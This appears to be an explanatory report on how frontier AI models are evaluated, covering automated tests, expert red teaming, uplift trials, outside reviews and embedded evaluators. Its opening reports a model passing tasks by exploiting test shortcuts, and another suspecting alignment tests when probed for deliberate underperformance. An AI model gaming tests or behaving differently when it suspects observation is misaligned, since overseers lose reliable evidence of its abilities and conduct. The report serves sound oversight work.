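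METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given level of reliability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. The automatic scores implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

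In the second, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it had reason to think that a high score might block its deployment. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. The score alone would have looked reassuring, but the reasoning leaves it unclear whether the model would behave the same way when it didn't suspect a test.

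### Automated tests and deep dives at OpenAI

Experts can't examine every update in depth. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated evaluations, with expert-led "deep dives" to check that those evaluations measure the right things.

The framework sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For self-improvement, a model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

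| | Scalable evaluations | Deep dives |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Automated tests of abilities that stand in for the real danger | Expert red teaming, consultations, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations |
| Trigger | Planned deployment of any covered model | A request from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group for more evidence, or a periodic check of the automated tests |
| Use of the result | Comparison with a score set in advance, which suggests that the model may have reached a threshold | Additional evidence on whether the model really has reached it |

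Covered models include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the automated results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. It can also ask for a deep dive when a model may be approaching the Critical threshold.

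This order saves expert time, but it means experts examine only the models that the automated tests flag. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, 10 of which have crossed a threshold. The automated tests flag 8 of those 10 and also 18 of the other 90. Deep dives on the 26 flagged models could clear the 18 false alarms, but nobody would examine the two dangerous models that the tests missed. At 100 hours each, the 26 deep dives would take 2,600 hours. Examining the remaining 74 models to find those two would take another 7,400 hours.

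To reduce such misses, OpenAI tests versions of the model that rarely refuse, gives them the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The periodic deep dives could also reveal that an automated test misses something. But OpenAI's framework has no fixed schedule for them, and the advisory group may recommend no further action if a model stays below the automated thresholds.

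The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, with oversight from a board committee. If the leadership sets aside the findings of a deep dive, the process can fail in the same way as the hands-on testing of GPT-4o.

### Expert red teaming

In expert red teaming, specialists such as biologists, security researchers or government staff test the model, usually with people who know it well. In an early account, *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, Anthropic estimated that this takes more than 100 hours per subject, partly because specialists have to learn how to get the most out of a model. The company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months.

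The fees are small for a company deciding whether to launch a frontier model. Even at $500 an hour, the top rate quoted for oncologists, 150 hours would cost $75,000. Finding suitable people is harder than paying them, and they need access to a model the developer has not yet released.

A successful attempt is strong evidence, because it shows directly that a weakness exists. Failure to find one is much weaker, since the experts may have run out of time or ideas. Two teams that work separately can at least estimate how much they have missed:

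Estimated total weaknesses = (number found by team A × number found by team B) / number found by both

If one team finds 10 weaknesses, the other finds 8, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about 6 remain. The formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

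Safety testers seem to do better when they work with a developer for longer. Describing its work with testers from US and British government institutes, Anthropic says that sustained collaboration uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations could. Anthropic also gave the testers internal documents to guide their search. This is the developer's own assessment, but it fits the earlier finding that specialists need many hours to learn how a model behaves.

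Red teaming is also hard to repeat. The experts follow their own hunches, and a developer can't publish a detailed record of a dangerous conversation. Anthropic responded by turning what experts learned into automated tests, which are repeatable but cover only what those experts thought to try.

Software may now do much of the searching as well. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had outperformed human participants in 23 of 24 safety tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). Even if people don't conduct every attack, they still have to decide which harms to look for, whether a model's answer would help an attacker, and how serious that would be.

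Experts can judge the last two questions without attacking the safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of biology experts who worked through their own scenarios with versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request. The experts scored how useful the guidance was for someone like themselves and for a novice. OpenAI included their views in its overall assessment before both launches.

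The experts' scores for novices were predictions, because no novices took part. An expert may overestimate beginners by assuming they would understand an instruction that leaves out something obvious to a professional, or underestimate them by not realising how far they could get by asking follow-up questions. The only way to check the predictions is to give the model to beginners.

### Uplift trials

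Researchers running an uplift trial randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or motivated. Graders should not know which group each participant was in.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest recent laboratory trial with novices. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little relevant experience attempted five biology tasks that together made up a longer workflow. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

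| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the task with the most notable difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main measure, four people with language models succeeded, compared with five without them, so there was no sign of an overall benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit. Participants with models also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps, with a probability of 81% to 96% that the effect on a given task was positive.

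The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. The margin of error for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points worse with models to about 6 points better, so models could have nearly doubled a completion rate of 6.6% without the trial detecting it.

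The problem is that very few people finished. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with a model, the number of participants needed in each group, by the same standards as in the earlier examples, is:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Success without a model | Success with a model | Approximate number needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 70 |
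| 50% | 60% | 380 |
| 50% | 75% | 55 |

If 6.6% of people complete the task without the model, a trial with about 76 people per group can reliably detect an increase only if the model raises the completion rate to about 22% or more. A developer might well want to detect a smaller effect, since doubling the number of people who could cause a disaster would be serious even if most people still failed.

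Larger trials are expensive because people have to do the work:

Cost = set-up + participants × hours per participant × (hourly pay + hourly cost of supervision and materials)

A trial in which 860 participants each spend 40 hours in a laboratory at $20 an hour would cost about $2.4 million before set-up, if supervision and materials cost another $50 an hour for each participant. Measuring easier, intermediate steps requires fewer participants because more of them complete those steps. The researchers then have to argue that progress on those steps is evidence about performance on the whole task.

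Even a very large trial has other problems. The tasks must be safe, so participants work on stand-ins for the tasks that worry the developer. Paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive. People in the internet-only group may also use AI secretly, as crowd workers have done. If a fifth of them used the same model with the same effect, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need about 56% more participants to compensate.

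New models come out faster than trials can be completed. A result published in 2026 about mid-2025 models can't settle whether a newer model is safe to release, but it can still show how well other evidence predicts what people do with a model. If a model scores highly on written biology questions but barely helps beginners in a laboratory, developers should be cautious about treating the written score as a measure of danger.

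### Expert review of a developer's case

Developers also make a written case that a model's risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

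An outside reviewer checks whether the evidence supports a company's safety claims. Such a review suits questions that nobody can test directly, such as whether the company's monitoring would catch a misaligned model in time. For an October 2025 review, METR used Anthropic's internal documents, the company's written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees.

A review can find that a conclusion is right but the argument for it is poor. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. The reviewers objected to its small sample, the framing of its questions and the limited range of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

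The reviewers said they would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. They accepted the conclusion because newer evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. Automatic scoring would be unlikely to produce a verdict like this, because the reviewers had to notice a flaw in the argument and then look for evidence that the developer hadn't used.

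Reviews vary greatly in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess whether the argument made sense but had few ways to check the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

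METR had much more access for an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

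The reviewers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After eleven weeks of expert work, the estimate was still very uncertain, and much of the uncertainty was about which analysis was right.

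The extra access led to a sharper disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing doesn't prove that the review changed the company's mind.

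Outsiders can't check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Another team couldn't repeat the assessment from the published version because it would lack the details, which is also why labs couldn't repeat most academic human evaluations. A table of what the reviewers could and couldn't discuss at least shows readers where the gaps are.

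Anthropic refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full report. Writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the missing information could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He argued that although commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, it did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

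Byrne's proposal would let a second group check the evidence without giving it to competitors. Its value would depend on whether the committee had advisers who could interpret the data, since even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read much of it.

### How much time assessors get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers days for assessments that used to take months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said some dangerous capabilities became apparent only after two months. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

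Automation can explain why tests got shorter without losing quality when the developer already knows what to measure, but it is a poor explanation for giving less time to people looking for unknown problems. An expert who needs 100 hours to understand a model can finish only part of the work by a five-day deadline.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days include about 21 working days. Five experts could complete 100 hours of red teaming in the first week, but a preference study with 20 raters and 784 one-hour comparisons would take 22.8 working days and just miss the deadline.

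Laboratory trials and in-depth reviews take far too long to fit into a short testing period. Hong and colleagues' trial ran from June to August, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. OpenAI describes a "multi-week process" in which outside experts reviewed its methods for estimating the worst that someone could do with a modified version of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Their advice changed the final tests. OpenAI asked for the review because few organisations outside the big labs could have run such experiments themselves.

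Assessors can avoid the release deadline by studying something that lasts longer than a single release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, of the risks from AI agents working inside four participating developers. Findings about a company's monitoring and security may still apply to its next model, whereas a test of one model's abilities may not.

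### The move to embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

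The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks developers to use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. When two teams reach different conclusions from the same evidence, readers get a rough idea of how much the conclusions depend on the assessor, as they would from a repeated study.

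Later that month, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start before they know what standard to apply.

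In October, Anthropic gave a METR team the access it had promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them. These terms don't apply to the lightweight October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the earlier arrangement. They expected future work to have different terms.

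OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. Evaluators with an employee's access can look for evidence that the developer left out, as well as check the developer's argument, which is all that a fixed set of documents allows.

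An Illinois law of July 2026 is the first in a US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union may also take up the idea. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, its AI Office asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models.

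### Too few, too late, not independent

A team of six can't examine everything that happens at a large AI company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't have enough staff for the job. The few organisations that do this work are also in demand elsewhere, and OpenAI counts METR among its hired assessors. More money would help with recruitment, but not immediately, because the work requires people who understand both frontier models and how tests of them go wrong.

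Small teams can partly compensate by choosing what to examine. An evaluator who picks ten internal decisions at random and asks for the full records will learn more about how the company behaves than one who reads the company's own report. Shared methods would also help. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

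The objection that assessments come too late is correct for the reviews published so far. METR's view of Anthropic's mid-July models appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. Annual audits will have the same problem, since developers now release several models a year. A late finding can still improve the next decision, but embedded evaluators could raise concerns during training, when the developer has more time to act on them.

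The hardest problem is keeping evaluators independent. Bak-Coleman's main complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is that many evaluation organisations share donors and staff with the AI industry. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the standard cannot deal with evaluators' fear of losing future access if they write a harsh report.

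Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". He argues that accountants with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's record is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. It reported that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate in May and that the company might have crossed a warning threshold in November. An organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would have published neither finding. But these cases can't show how often evaluators soften a judgment or choose a less awkward question, because outsiders wouldn't see it happen. They also don't resolve the problem of redactions, because the developer still decides what the public may read.

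Paying assessors creates a more ordinary conflict of interest, because even a fixed fee gives them a reason to want the next contract. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never on condition of a particular result, and some decline. It also reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and correct factual errors. A common fund that chose the assessors would weaken both incentives, but Anthropic notes that there is no settled system for funding this work. It plans to make proposals by 15 December for how governments could support it.

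An independent assessor with enough staff and time may still have no effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding assessors may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Gyges is more critical, because Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. A legal duty to hold audits removes that option, but a developer could still launch after a critical audit unless the law or its own rules specified which findings must stop a launch.
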